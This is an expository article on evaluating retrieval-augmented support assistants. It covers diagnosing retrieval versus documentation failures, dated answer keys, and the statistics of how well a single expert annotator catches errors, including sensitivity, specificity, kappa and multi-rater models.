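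The definition has a serious limitation when documents may be out of date. Joren and colleagues deliberately allow the plausible answer to be false, since the test has to work when the true answer is unknown. A help page that still gives last year's export limit therefore counts as sufficient context for a question about the limit.

### Was the answer anywhere in the collection?

If the retrieved passages were insufficient, the operator still does not know whether to improve the search or write a new page. Jiang and colleagues therefore apply the test twice at the Argonne supercomputing centre, once to the passages the support assistant retrieved and once to its whole document collection. Reading the whole collection for every question is impractical, so they approximate the second check with a broader search that rewords the question and matches keywords. For a complex question, the program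 lists the facts an answer needs and looks for each essential one.

Suppose the customer with the question about exporting invoices asks it in April, when the limit is 2,000 and no longer 500.

| What happens | Passages sufficient? | Collection sufficient? | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| The search finds the current page, and the assistant answers 2,000 | Yes | Not needed | No failure |
| The search finds the current page, but the assistant answers 1,000 | Yes | Not needed | Model |
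| The search finds only a page about importing invoices, although the right page exists | No | Yes | Retrieval |
| Nobody has written about the limit | No | No | Documentation |
| The search finds an old page, and the assistant answers 500 | Yes | Not needed | No failure, although the answer is wrong |

The Argonne program works through 28 rules and stops at the first one that applies. It checks for failed tools first, so that an outage does not count as a bad answer. It also checks the passages before the quality of the answer, because otherwise it would often attribute errors to the model that poor passages caused. The part that assesses the passages never receives the answer.

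None of this exposes the old page in the last row. The program does search separately for evidence on each claim in the answer, and it might find a recent release note with the figure of 2,000. But the rules would then attribute the failure to the model, because the answer followed its passages and was still wrong. The developers would look for a fault in the model while the old page stayed in place.

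Diagnosis is harder still when an assistant searches several times and uses each result to decide what to look for next. In *When Failures Propagate*, Pothuru, Setty and Vidra (2026) inserted a fault at a chosen step, let the assistant carry on from there, and tested whether different methods could locate the fault. A method based on whether the retrieved text covered the question blamed the first step in 96% of all failures, so it located 91% of first-step faults but none of the later ones. An LLM judge and a method that repaired one step at a time located only 25–48% of the later faults.

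### What the diagnosis achieved at Argonne

Jiang and colleagues ran their program on 2,174 answers from 1,229 real support sessions, before and after revising it. The number of answers it could neither judge healthy nor assign a cause of failure fell from 900 (41.4%) to 309 (14.2%). Most of the improvement came from fixing the check on the passages. In the earlier version, this check had produced no verdict for 729 answers, 684 of which were left without a diagnosis. With the check working, the program judged 198 of those 684 healthy and attributed 150 to the documentation and 147 to retrieval.

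A program could also reduce the undiagnosed share by guessing, so it matters more whether the diagnoses are right. Experts labelled 150 of the answers, all from sessions outside the pilot on which the team had first developed the program. The program agreed with the experts on 108 answers (72%) before the revisions and 123 (82%) afterwards. But the team had used 98 of these labels to choose the revisions. On the 52 it had held back, agreement rose from 35 (67%) to 40 (77%). Even if the revisions corrected five of these diagnoses and spoiled none, chance alone would produce a result at least that lopsided, in either direction, about 6% of the time. The labels also cannot give an accuracy rate for all 2,174 answers, because the team did not draw the labelled sample uniformly from them.

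Wrongly diagnosing missing documentation is one of the more serious errors, because a writer may then produce a page that already exists. In an earlier comparison, the version the team adopted made this mistake five times, while an LLM judge working alone made it once. The team still preferred the rules, because people can inspect them and predict what they will do.

At Argonne, 76% of the expected facts missing from the retrieved passages were already in the collection, so there is a real risk that new pages written to supply missing facts would duplicate existing ones. The other 24% is an upper limit on what the writers had left out, because the researchers searched an offline copy that held only part of the live collection. *Analyzing Quality-Latency-Resource Trade-offs in a Technical Documentation RAG Assistant Using LoRA Adaptation* reports a different pattern, with only 19 of 100 errors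 coming from retrieval and 53 being failures of exactness, such as a wrong port number. The Argonne figures count missing facts and the second set counts wrong answers, but an operator still cannot assume that another organization's breakdown applies to its own assistant.

### Testing a diagnosis by repairing the fault

If a missing page caused the failures, supplying it should help. The Argonne program had found questions about AI coding assistants for which the collection had no information on five named tools. The team drafted a page, which the person responsible for that content approved. Putting the page directly into the model's prompt raised the share of expected facts that the model used from 0.070 to 0.202. With an unrelated page of the same size, the share was 0.060, so the extra text alone did not produce the gain.

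They also scored the completeness of answers to 68 real questions, four of which the new page could help with. A null run gives a rough estimate of the noise.

| Completeness | Before | Null run | With the new page |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four relevant questions, Claude Opus | 0.118 | 0.127 | 0.299 |
| Four relevant questions, GPT | 0.098 | 0.089 | 0.173 |
| 64 other questions, Claude Opus | 0.437 | 0.447 | 0.411 |
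| 64 other questions, GPT | 0.348 | 0.365 | 0.370 |

Completeness improved where it should have and changed little elsewhere, which supports the diagnosis. The four answers also became more faithful to their sources. Correctness scores rose too, but Jiang and colleagues do not claim this as an effect, because the null run had moved that score by 0.072 for one model.

With only four questions, one unusual answer could account for much of an average. Putting the page into the prompt also bypassed the search. The assistant already fails to find much of what its collection contains and may also miss a new page, so 0.202 is the most that users could expect. The team had not yet added any page of this kind to the live collection.

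### Documents that the search missed

*Re:CAP* (Joshi, Bhathena and colleagues, 2026) provides independent evidence on retrieval from two live assistants at JPMorgan Chase, with about 123 million and about 70 million passages. Its method lists the topics that an answer and its passages cover, generates questions about topics that seem to be missing, and runs these through the same search engine. An LLM judge keeps any document that adds something new, and the process repeats for up to three rounds.

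The team audited 200 real queries for each assistant and found missed material for nearly all of them. Three annotators reviewed 180 of the documents the judge had kept, without knowing its verdicts. By majority vote, they judged that 73.9% of these documents added information the original answer lacked (95% confidence interval: 67% to 80%).

The audit can find new information that the user did not need. One user asked why a technology company's share price had been falling. The audit found that the answer had omitted a share buyback and an acquisition, which may interest an investor but hardly explain a fall. The 73.9% also covers only documents that the judge had kept, so it does not show how many useful ones the audit overlooked. To test that, the researchers removed relevant passages from the search results for 91 benchmark questions, and Re:CAP recovered at least 98% of the passages.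 However, the search engine had already found all of these passages, so they were probably easier to recover than documents it had never returned.

Auditing a query takes 250–500 language model calls and had a median cost of about $1.70 at the bank, so Joshi and colleagues recommend auditing a sample before major changes to the search. Re:CAP cannot find a gap in the collection itself. It may also miss evidence that a page is outdated, such as a release note with the new invoice limit, because it discards documents that the judge classifies as contradictory.

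### Taking questions from users

To find out what the document collection lacks, an evaluator needs questions from another source. Many teams instead have a language model write test questions from the documents, which is cheap but guarantees that every question can be answered from the collection.

*Beyond Benchmark Scores* (Kucia and Gawlik, 2026) compared 1,851 generated questions with 322 that students at a Warsaw university faculty said they had recently needed answered. All the generated questions had a source page, but the evaluators could not identify one for 157 of the students' questions (49%). Not all of these reveal a gap that a writer could fill, since some needed live or personal data and others were too vague.

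Even among the students' questions that had a source page, the search placed the right page in the top five results for only 53–55%, depending on the search method, compared with 82–90% of the generated questions. A program that always returned the five most requested pages, whatever the question, would have scored 54.5% on the students' questions. An evaluator who saw only the score could therefore mistake the popularity of a few pages for a working search. *Can we Evaluate RAGs with Synthetic Data?* (2025) also reports consistently lower scores on human-written questions than on generated ones.

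Generated questions can also make a task look harder than it is. Hussain and Nielbo (2026), in *The Coverage Illusion*, studied the assistant of the Danish national encyclopedia, which declines to answer if its search finds nothing. Tests with generated questions suggested that over 90% of queries needed a language model to rewrite them before the search, a slow and expensive step. For real users, who typed short phrases such as "human anatomy", a search without rewriting found something for 72.2% of queries. Some of those users may still have needed the rewriting, because a search can find a document that doesn't contain the answer.

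Evaluators also have to decide how to count repeated questions. At Argonne, the most common opening question appeared 33 times. All 33 belong in an estimate of how often users get wrong answers, but they should count once in a list of faults to repair. Documentation gaps appeared rarer at Argonne when the researchers counted every repeat, because questions about them recurred less often.

Real users' questions don't cover pages that nobody has asked about yet, such as the instructions for a feature that comes out next week. Generated questions can check whether the search finds those pages, but neither kind of question shows whether a page is accurate.

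### Dating the documents and the answer key

An operator should keep a dated copy of the whole collection each time it rebuilds the index. Saving only the retrieved passages, as AFAS did, lets someone check later whether those passages were sufficient, but not whether a better page existed that day. Dated copies also help distinguish an outdated page from an outdated index. If the writers corrected the invoice limit on Tuesday and the assistant still answered 500 on Thursday, the copy from the latest rebuild will show that the index held the old text. In that case the page is already correct, and the operator should rebuild the index more often.

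Researchers already evaluate search engines over time in this way. *LongEval at CLEF 2025* (Cancellieri, El-Ebshihy and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest in which 19 teams' systems had to search web pages and scientific articles as the collections changed. However, saved copies of documents also preserve their errors, so if a help page was wrong in April, the April copy is wrong too.

The answer key needs dates too. It should contain "500 until March 14, 2,000 from March 15" instead of "500". An evaluator can then use the same key to grade answers from February and April, and can replay February's questions in April without penalising the assistant for giving the new limit. Ahmed and colleagues recommend adding periods of validity to the documents as well, and linking old rules to the ones that replaced them.

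An older answer is sometimes the right one. *RAG System for Supporting Japanese Litigation Procedures* (2025) gives the example of a medical negligence trial, where the relevant knowledge is what was available when the doctor acted. An assistant that relied on the latest research would judge the doctor by a standard that did not yet exist. Evaluators may therefore need to grade the date in an answer as well as the fact. *Harnessing Temporal Databases for Systematic Evaluation of Factual Time-Sensitive Question-Answering* (2025) found that eight models' scores on Wikipedia questions were on average 21.7% lower when both had to be right than when only the fact did.

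Version histories can supply many of the dates. *VersionRAG* (2025) links 869 questions to dated versions of software documentation and 547 to dated versions of five British Acts of Parliament. Two people checked 120 of the reference answers and found only two that put the versions in the wrong order.

*NuggetIndex* (2026) stores individual facts with a start and an end date. If a statement disappears from a page in a later revision, the program takes that revision's date as the end of its validity. It also ends a fact's validity when a conflicting value with a later start date has at least two pieces of evidence. Otherwise, the fact remains valid indefinitely unless the text gives an end date. The method works when someone edits the page, but if nobody does and the new invoice limit appears only in one release note, the program will keep treating the old limit of 500 as current.

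### Two verdicts and a check against the product

A reviewer who gives each answer a single mark has to decide whether to penalise the assistant for following a wrong page. The reviewer can avoid that choice by recording separately whether the answer is supported and whether it is correct. Suppose that, of 200 answers, 150 are supported and correct, 20 are supported but wrong, 10 are correct but unsupported, and 20 are neither. The manager learns that 80% of the answers were correct. The documentation team gets 20 pages to examine from the supported but wrong answers, and 10 topics that may need a page from the correct but unsupported ones. Only the last 20 answers still need the sufficient-context test, to find out whether the search, the model or a missing page was responsible.

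A supported answer can be wrong even when the page is accurate. Lassche and colleagues mention a question about a nursing organisation, which is subject to different laws. An assistant that repeats the page's general rule would misinform this customer. The writers could add the exception to the page, or the developers could make the assistant ask what kind of organisation the question is about.

A reviewer's judgment of whether an answer is correct is useful only if it rests on a source other than the documents. For a software company, the most direct source is the product. A reviewer can try to export 501 invoices and see what happens. For a tax rate or a voting deadline, the source is the law or the authority that sets it. At ten minutes per answer, checking 100 answers takes about two working days, so most operators will have to check a sample.

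The sample has to be random, because reviewers who check only answers that customers complained about will miss the errors that customers believed. The sample should also include unsupported answers, because some of those will turn out to be correct. If a reviewer tests 60 randomly chosen supported answers and finds six wrong, the estimated error rate among supported answers is 10%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5% to 20%. If all 60 are correct, the true error rate could still be almost 5%. An outdated page that affects one question in a thousand will probably not appear in the sample.

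Testing the product can also mislead, because the reviewer's account may have permissions that the customer's lacks, or the test system may already run next month's version. The reviewer should therefore use the same version and settings as the customer, and record the date. Some answers can't be tested, such as advice on which of two working methods better suits a customer's company, so the reviewer has to rely on their own judgement.

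## What one expert's judgements can and cannot show

When reviewers rely on their own judgement, the evaluation depends on how well they spot mistakes. Lassche and colleagues defend using a single annotator at AFAS by arguing that experts on the topic "likely spot some if not all, mistakes", although they list three kinds of mistake that people find hard to detect. The difference between some and all matters because an annotator who catches nearly every wrong answer and one who catches half can report the same pass rate for assistants of very different quality.

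### Why a rating may not match the truth

An annotator with a *bias* consistently leans in one direction, for example by passing anything that sounds confident. An *inconsistent* annotator gives the same answer different verdicts on different days. Two careful annotators may have a *legitimate difference of opinion* about what makes an answer good. *Selection*, as when AFAS employees chose which answers to rate, can distort the overall result even if every verdict is right. Collecting more ratings from the same person reduces only the effect of inconsistency.

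People with the same training can still have large individual biases. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) had three psychiatrists rate 360 chatbot replies to invented messages about mental health. They used the same scoring guide but leaned in different directions, with gaps of up to 1.69 points on a five-point scale. A chatbot could look mediocre with one of them as its only judge and good with another. *Soda-Eval* (2024) found smaller differences when annotators checked problems that GPT-4 had flagged in conversations. Individual annotators accepted between 77% and 91% of the problems as real, though part of that range may come from the examples, since the annotators did not all check the same ones.

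To measure an annotator's inconsistency, an evaluator has to ask the same person to judge the same answer twice. *CQA-EVAL* (Bologna, Pan and colleagues, 2025) tried this with six physicians who were judging answers to patients' questions, but each physician re-judged only six answers, too few to support a conclusion. A perfectly consistent annotator can still be wrong every time, for example if they believe that a deleted button still exists.

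Jafari and colleagues interviewed the psychiatrists in their study and concluded that their ratings differed because they had different clinical philosophies. One prioritised safety, another prioritised keeping the user engaged, and the third prioritised the user's culture. On this view, averaging their ratings produces a compromise that none of them would defend. The interviews are good evidence that the psychiatrists had reasons for their ratings, but people can also come up with a coherent reason for a careless rating after they have given it.

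*Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (Lin, Hirota and colleagues, 2026) raises the same doubt about nine experts who had scored business proposals. The researchers adjusted a language model to score proposals as each expert had, then added the expert's written criteria. With the criteria, the model matched seven of the nine experts less often. The experts had written the criteria after scoring, so they may have described how they thought they should judge rather than how they did. The method of adjusting the model may also partly explain the result.

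An annotator's opinion matters less when the question is factual, such as whether a button exists. But two annotators can still rate the same answer differently without either being mistaken. AFAS employees marked down a true answer because they knew a better one, while a colleague who took "truthfulness" literally would have given it five stars.

Selection bias can arise even if the evaluator draws the answers at random, because annotators may decline to judge some of them. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions*, Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues (2026) let ten physicians abstain when they lacked the expertise to mark a language model's answer. The median abstention rate was 2.7% for the easiest questions and 13.7% for the hardest. The models also did worse on hard questions, with the best model answering 76% of the easiest correctly and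 47% of the hardest. A single annotator who likewise abstained more often on hard questions would make an assistant look better than it is.

A few abstentions can change the result of a close comparison. In *MARO* (2026), six reviewers compared two systems that answer questions about Korean policy reports, using 240 pairs of answers. One reviewer marked eight pairs as impossible to assess for correctness. Without those eight, one system led by 0.142 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.004 to 0.283. After the reviewer rated the pairs again, the lead was 0.117 and the interval, from −0.023 to 0.258, included a tie.

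### One judge for everything, or a different judge for each answer

An evaluation has a single annotator if one person judges all the answers or if many people judge one answer each. These two arrangements hide different things. Suppose that annotators' biases average out to zero across all possible annotators, with a standard deviation of 0.5 stars, and that ratings vary by another 1 star for other reasons, such as the quality of the answers.

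If one person rates 154 answers, the usual formula gives the average a standard error of 1/√154 ≈ 0.08 stars. But that person's bias is part of every rating and does not average out, so the real uncertainty is

√(0.5² + 1²/154) ≈ 0.51 stars,

about six times as large. Nothing in the ratings reveals this, because a strict judge of good answers produces the same numbers as a fair judge of mediocre ones. If 154 people each rate one randomly assigned answer, most of the bias cancels out and the uncertainty is only

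√((0.5² + 1²)/154) ≈ 0.09 stars.

The average is then much more trustworthy, but the individual ratings are less so, because nobody can tell whether a two-star answer was poor or had a strict judge. This is a drawback for a study like the one at AFAS, which compared a metric with the ratings answer by answer. In this example, bias accounts for a fifth of the variation in the ratings, so even a metric that measured quality perfectly could not have an ordinary correlation with them above √0.8 ≈ 0.89.

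The employees' individual biases also cancel out only if questions are assigned to them at random. If a strict payroll specialist judges all the payroll answers, those answers will seem worse than the rest. A bias that all the employees share, perhaps because they learned the product from the same help pages, remains in the average no matter how many of them take part.

### From a pass rate to the share of correct answers

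The effect of an annotator's mistakes is easiest to calculate when each verdict is a pass or a fail. Let π be the true share of correct answers. Let *Se* (sensitivity) be the chance that the annotator passes a correct answer, and *Sp* (specificity) the chance that the annotator fails a wrong one. The observed pass rate *q* is then

*q* = π*Se* + (1 − π)(1 − *Sp*).

The first term covers correct answers that pass, and the second covers wrong answers that slip through. Solving for π gives

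π = (*q* + *Sp* − 1) / (*Se* + *Sp* − 1).

Epidemiologists call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator and use it to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test. It requires *Se* + *Sp* to be greater than 1, which means the annotator must be more likely to pass a correct answer than a wrong one.

Three annotators who each pass 800 of 1,000 answers could be judging very different assistants.

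| *Se* | *Sp* | Wrong answers passed | Correct answers failed | True share of correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.50 | 167 | 33 | 67% |
| 0.95 | 0.70 | 69 | 38 | 77% |
| 0.90 | 0.95 | 6 | 88 | 88% |

The annotator who misses half the mistakes scores the assistant at 88%, which is 13 points too high, and the strict one scores it at 67%, which is 8 points too low. Judging more answers would not narrow this range.

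An evaluator who knows *Se* and *Sp* can correct the pass rate, but the corrected estimate is less precise. With 200 answers, a pass rate of 80% has a standard error of 2.8 percentage points. The correction divides this by *Se* + *Sp* − 1, so for the annotator in the first row the standard error of π is 2.8/0.45 ≈ 6.3 points. Any uncertainty about *Se* and *Sp* increases it further.

### How many mistakes experts miss

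To find out how many mistakes experts catch, researchers can plant some and count. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* reports on an experiment of this kind that Biro and colleagues published in 2025. Twenty practising primary care physicians reviewed and edited 18 AI-drafted replies to patients. Four drafts contained serious errors:

- a misspelt medication name
- outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination
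- a failure to recognise signs of a possible blood clot
- a child's diabetic emergency, dismissed as a stomach bug.

For each of the four errors, at least 65% of the physicians missed it, and between 35% and 45% sent the faulty draft without any edits. Only one physician caught and corrected all four. On average, the physicians caught at most 1.4 errors, yet 90% said they trusted the AI's performance.

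Their task closely resembles that of an AFAS employee who reads a draft before it goes to a customer. However, the task was simulated, and no patient would have suffered from a missed error. An annotator asked to rate an answer's truthfulness may also read more sceptically than an employee clearing an inbox. Four errors are too few to estimate a general detection rate. But if an annotator caught 35% of wrong answers and passed 95% of correct ones, an 80% pass rate would mean that only half the answers were correct.

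In *EduPanel* (2026), Dong, Lin and Lee measured both false alarms and misses. Twelve people with teaching experience checked an AI judge's scores for 12 teaching videos. The researchers had altered some scores by at least two points on a five-point scale, which left 26 usable planted errors. They told participants that the AI could be wrong but not that they had planted errors. Participants disagreed with 44% of the planted scores and 10% of the scores that were about right. If agreement counts as a pass, *Se* is about 0.90 and *Sp* about 0.44, so a pass rate of 80% corresponds to 71% of answers being correct.

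The participants caught 55% of the errors that were four points off, but only 29% of those two points off. The researchers had also removed errors that people could not verify from the video alone, so mistakes that require outside knowledge might be even harder to catch. People who noticed an error did not always act on it. They revised 21% of their own ratings after seeing a planted score, barely more than the 17% after seeing a correct one.

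Both experiments indicate that experts spot some mistakes but don't usually spot them all. Neither tested support staff on their own product. An employee who uses the software every day may notice at once when an answer mentions a menu that doesn't exist, so *Sp* at AFAS, which nobody has measured, could be much higher than 0.44.

### How much experts agree

Without planted errors, researchers usually report how often annotators agree. Raw agreement, the share of answers that get the same verdict from both annotators, can be high by chance. Two people who each pass 90% of answers at random will agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of them. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

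κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ),

where *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ the agreement expected by chance, given how often each annotator passes an answer. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. If the two people agree on 85% of the answers, kappa is (0.85 − 0.82)/0.18 ≈ 0.17. If each had passed only half the answers, chance agreement would have been 50%, and the same 85% would have given a kappa of 0.70.

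Kappa depends on the mix of answers as well as on the annotators. In the study by Philipp and colleagues, the physicians agreed on 89% of the answers from a small language model and on 83% of those from a larger model from the same family. Yet kappa was lower for the small model (0.62 against 0.66), because so few of its answers were correct that chance agreement was high.

Many studies don't report how often their annotators agreed. Bologna and colleagues found agreement statistics in only four of 14 studies in which experts had annotated clinical answers. Two recent studies of more personal conversations do report them. In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025) had three communication experts answer questions about the empathy in 200 conversations. In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior*,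 Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026) collected 488 ratings from 27 clinicians, who judged how concerning a chatbot's replies to simulated vulnerable users were.

| Study | What the experts judged | Experts | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bologna and colleagues | Correctness of answers to patients | 6 physicians, 3 per answer | Kappa 0.74 |
| Philipp and colleagues | Correctness of answers to medical exam questions | 10 physicians | Kappa 0.61; raw agreement 84% |
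| Kumar and colleagues | Empathy in messages of support | 3 communication experts | Kappa 0.11 to 0.84, median 0.58 |
| Weilnhammer and colleagues | Concerning behaviour in mental health conversations | 27 clinicians | Intraclass correlation 0.31 |
| Jafari and colleagues | Safety and quality of mental health replies | 3 psychiatrists | Intraclass correlation 0.09 to 0.30 |

The intraclass correlation is roughly the share of the variation in ratings that comes from the answers and not from the raters. It is not on the same scale as kappa, which itself has different versions. Bologna and colleagues use a version that assumes raters choosing at random would use each category equally often, which gives higher values when most answers are good. Kumar and colleagues use one that counts close ratings as partial agreement.

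Even so, agreement tends to be higher on matters of fact. Kumar and colleagues' experts mostly agreed on how much practical advice a message contained (0.77) but not on whether it conveyed an understanding of the other person's feelings (0.29). Bologna and colleagues' physicians agreed fairly well on correctness and poorly on whether an answer explained the risks (0.24 to 0.43, depending on the method). When they judged single sentences instead of whole answers, agreement on correctness rose to about 0.9, while agreement on relevance fell from 0.71 to about 0.3. These results are moderately reassuring for a support desk, where most questions are factual, but the psychiatrists disagreed most about suicide and self-harm, where a bad reply does the most damage.

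Clear criteria seem to help raters agree. In *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026), raters reached substantial agreement on replies to users with symptoms of psychosis, using criteria the researchers drew up with psychologists and psychiatrists. But the team left using domain experts as raters to future work. People without a clinical approach of their own may find it easier to follow someone else's rules, so psychiatrists might have agreed with each other less.

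### Why agreement does not prove correctness

Two annotators who share a false belief can agree perfectly and both be wrong. They may have read the same outdated help page or settled on the same conventions. *Common Law Annotations* (Lee, DeLucia and colleagues, 2023) examines how such conventions arise. Pairs of researchers wrote guidelines for rating replies from dialogue systems. Two of the pairs discussed and repeated their ratings until their average kappa reached 0.7, a level many researchers would accept as sufficient. The members of each pair agreed more with each other than with the members of the other pair, although both pairs had started from the same definitions. Each pair had become reliable by its own rules, but where the two sets of rules conflicted, at most one could be right.

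Seeing the same AI output can also make people's judgements more alike. In the study by Dong and colleagues, agreement among the twelve participants, on a scale similar to kappa's, rose from 0.38 to 0.50 after they saw the AI judge's scores and reasons. Their ratings also became more accurate, but the improvement was smaller when the researchers measured it against a reference based only on the participants' earlier ratings. Similarly, two employees who check the same chatbot draft may both approve it because it reads fluently.

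A single expert can also agree closely with an LLM judge because both define the risks in the same way. A psychiatrist who co-wrote the study by Weilnhammer and colleagues scored 270 whole conversations. These scores matched the LLM judge's with an intraclass correlation of 0.73, far above the 0.31 for agreement among the 27 clinicians, who rated single replies. Whole conversations contain more information than single replies, which may explain much of the gap. But the psychiatrist had also helped to choose the risks the judge scored, so the two may have shared a definition that other clinicians would not use.

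### How many annotators it takes

An evaluator cannot work out *Se* and *Sp* from the verdicts alone if there are more unknowns than independent numbers in the data.

| Arrangement | Independent numbers in the data | Unknowns |
|---|---|---|
| One annotator | 1 | 3 |
| Two annotators, one group of answers | 3 | 5 |
| Two annotators, two groups of answers | 6 | 6 |
| Three annotators, one group of answers | 7 | 7 |

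One annotator's verdicts give a single pass rate, which is not enough to determine π, *Se* and *Sp*, so all three rows of the earlier table fit the same 80%. A second round of verdicts from the same person does not solve the problem, because that person's false beliefs will still affect the verdicts.

Two annotators who judge the same answers produce four possible combinations of verdicts. The four shares add up to 100%, so only three are independent, which is too few to determine the five unknowns: π and each annotator's *Se* and *Sp*. Suppose both annotators pass 715 of 1,000 answers, both fail 115, and they disagree on 170. Each has a pass rate of 80%, and kappa is 0.47. If their errors are independent, these results fit an assistant that is right 77% of the time, judged by two annotators with an *Se* of 0.95 and an *Sp* of 0.70. They also fit an assistant that is right 88% of the time,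 judged by two annotators with an *Se* of 0.90 and an *Sp* of 0.95. The assistant's accuracy therefore cannot be determined from the pass rates and kappa alone.

A second group of answers doubles the data but adds only one unknown, the share of correct answers in that group. Statisticians credit this solution to Hui and Walter. An evaluator could use payroll and bookkeeping questions, for example, if the assistant is better at one topic than the other. If it did equally well on both, the second group would only repeat the information in the first. The method also assumes that each annotator is equally good at spotting mistakes in both topics, which seems doubtful if an employee knows payroll much better. The six numbers are just enough to estimate the six unknowns, so they can't also be used to check that assumption.

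Three annotators produce eight combinations of verdicts and therefore seven independent numbers, enough for π and three pairs of error rates. This is the idea behind the model of Dawid and Skene. To see how a third person helps, write *J* for an annotator's *Se* + *Sp* − 1, which measures how well that person tells correct answers from wrong ones. For annotators 1 and 2, with pass rates *q*₁ and *q*₂,

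share that both pass − *q*₁*q*₂ = π(1 − π)*J*₁*J*₂.

Three annotators give three such equations, one for each pair. Comparing the equations shows who is best at telling correct answers from wrong ones, and the share of answers that all three pass then helps to determine π. The evaluator still has to assume that the annotators do better than chance, because otherwise a solution with the correct and wrong answers swapped fits equally well.

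All of this requires the annotators' errors to be independent, meaning that once we know whether an answer is correct, one annotator's verdict doesn't help predict another's. If two annotators each miss 30% of wrong answers independently, both will miss the same 9% of them. But if they trust the same outdated page, they may both miss the full 30%.

Annotators' errors can be dependent even if the annotators share no sources and never talk to each other, because some mistakes are harder to see than others. Suppose half the wrong answers contain blatant mistakes, which each annotator catches 95% of the time, and half contain subtle ones, which each catches 5% of the time. Each annotator then catches 50% of the wrong answers overall. If the errors were independent, three annotators would all miss 12.5% of the wrong answers. But they would all miss about 43%, and the calculation would count most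 of the subtle mistakes as correct answers.

Several reviewers can all miss the same mistake. A video in the study by Dong and colleagues placed the copying of DNA in the wrong phase of cell division. All twelve participants accepted the explanation as essentially correct, though one remarked that they lacked the knowledge to judge it. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and found a similar pattern in AI reviewers. The best system caught 71 errors and all the systems together caught 93, so extra reviewers helped a lot. The seven errors that every system missed were all omissions, where Litvak had deleted information instead of inserting a mistake. A panel of support experts could likewise miss a warning that the assistant should have included.

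### Comparing two versions with the same annotator

An annotator with unknown error rates can still be useful for comparing two versions of an assistant. If *Se* and *Sp* are the same for both, the mistakes partly cancel, and

*q*₂ − *q*₁ = (π₂ − π₁)(*Se* + *Sp* − 1).

The observed difference is smaller than the true one but has the same sign, as long as the annotator does better than chance. Suppose an update raises the share of correct answers from 70% to 80%. With an annotator whose *Se* is 0.95 and *Sp* is 0.50, the pass rate would rise from 81.5% to 86%, or 4.5 points instead of 10. Without knowing either error rate, the operator could conclude that the update helped, but not by how much.

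The smaller difference is harder to detect. The operator would need about 1,050 answers from each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement with this annotator, compared with about 290 with a perfect one.

The error rates may change between the two versions, however, either because the annotator becomes stricter or more lenient (rater drift) or because the assistant begins to make different kinds of mistake. A newer model might invent fewer menus but more often leave out an exception that applies to the customer. Suppose version 1 is right 80% of the time and the annotator catches 70% of its mistakes. Version 2 is right 75% of the time, but its mistakes are subtler and the annotator catches half of them. If the annotator passes 95% of correct answers from both, the pass rate rises from 82% to almost 84%, although version 2 gives customers 50 more wrong answers in every thousand.

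## When one annotator is enough, and what to add when it is not

Despite these problems, Hamel Husain and Shreya Shankar argue in hamel.dev's *AI Evals* that most small and medium-sized companies should appoint a single domain expert as a "benevolent dictator" with the last word on quality. This might be a psychologist for a mental health chatbot, or a lawyer for a tool that analyses legal documents. Husain and Shankar have taught more than 5,000 engineers and product managers to evaluate AI products, and they present this advice as an opinion about what works in most cases. They accept that a large company, or one that serves several cultures, may need more annotators.

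### The case for one judge

Their argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. One person applies one set of criteria, so similar answers get similar verdicts.
2. One person decides faster than a group, so the company can read more answers and repair faults sooner.
3. When one person decides, everyone knows who is responsible.
4. What counts as a good answer is partly the company's choice, and somebody has to make it.
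5. A company that wants to improve its product should therefore let one expert judge the answers.

The second premise is hard to dispute, because two people who judge every answer and then discuss their differences need more than twice as much time as one. Husain and Shankar themselves qualify the first premise with what they call criteria drift, in which reviewers change their minds about what is good as they read. An expert may at first approve of a support assistant that passes every refund request to a human, as company policy requires, and realise only after several conversations how much this annoys customers. This discovery is useful to the company, but the expert's earlier and later verdicts now follow different criteria. The earlier and later pass rates are comparable only if the expert judges the earlier answers again.

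The argument depends most on the fourth premise. A company can decide whether its assistant should suggest a workaround or only say that a feature does not exist. An expert with the authority to make that decision sets the standard, so they can choose badly but cannot misreport it. Whether the export limit is 500 or 2,000 is a matter of fact, which the same expert can get wrong. How far one judge is enough therefore depends on how the company wants to use the verdicts.

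| Purpose | Is one judge enough? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Finding faults to repair | Usually | Someone can confirm each fault separately, for example by looking for the button |
| Comparing two versions | Often | The judge's habits affect both versions, though perhaps not equally |
| Publishing an error rate | No | Nobody knows how many mistakes the judge missed |
| Claiming that the assistant is safe | No | The claim depends on the dangers that the judge did not notice |
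| Judging answers to contested questions | No | Another expert's verdict may be just as defensible |

Even a search for faults can end too early. Husain and Shankar recommend reading at least 100 varied conversations and continuing until no new kinds of failure appear. A single expert who never notices missing warnings will reach that point without having listed them as a failure.

Most of the evidence on comparing versions comes from machine translation. Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*, had three professional translators rate every output of 15 English–German and 13 English–Chinese systems. They then simulated smaller studies from these ratings and counted how often a second study confirmed the first one's findings. They strongly recommend having the same person judge every system's translation of a given text,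 because a strict judge then penalises all the systems alike.

The translators often disagreed about individual documents. When two of them ranked the systems on a single document, the average rank correlation was 0.40 for German and 0.29 for Chinese. Over all the documents they shared, it rose to 0.69 and 0.85. Many of their disagreements evidently cancelled out, which is encouraging for a company with one judge. But the correlations are still below 1, so a different translator would have ranked some systems differently. Riley and colleagues therefore advise dividing the texts equally among several raters.

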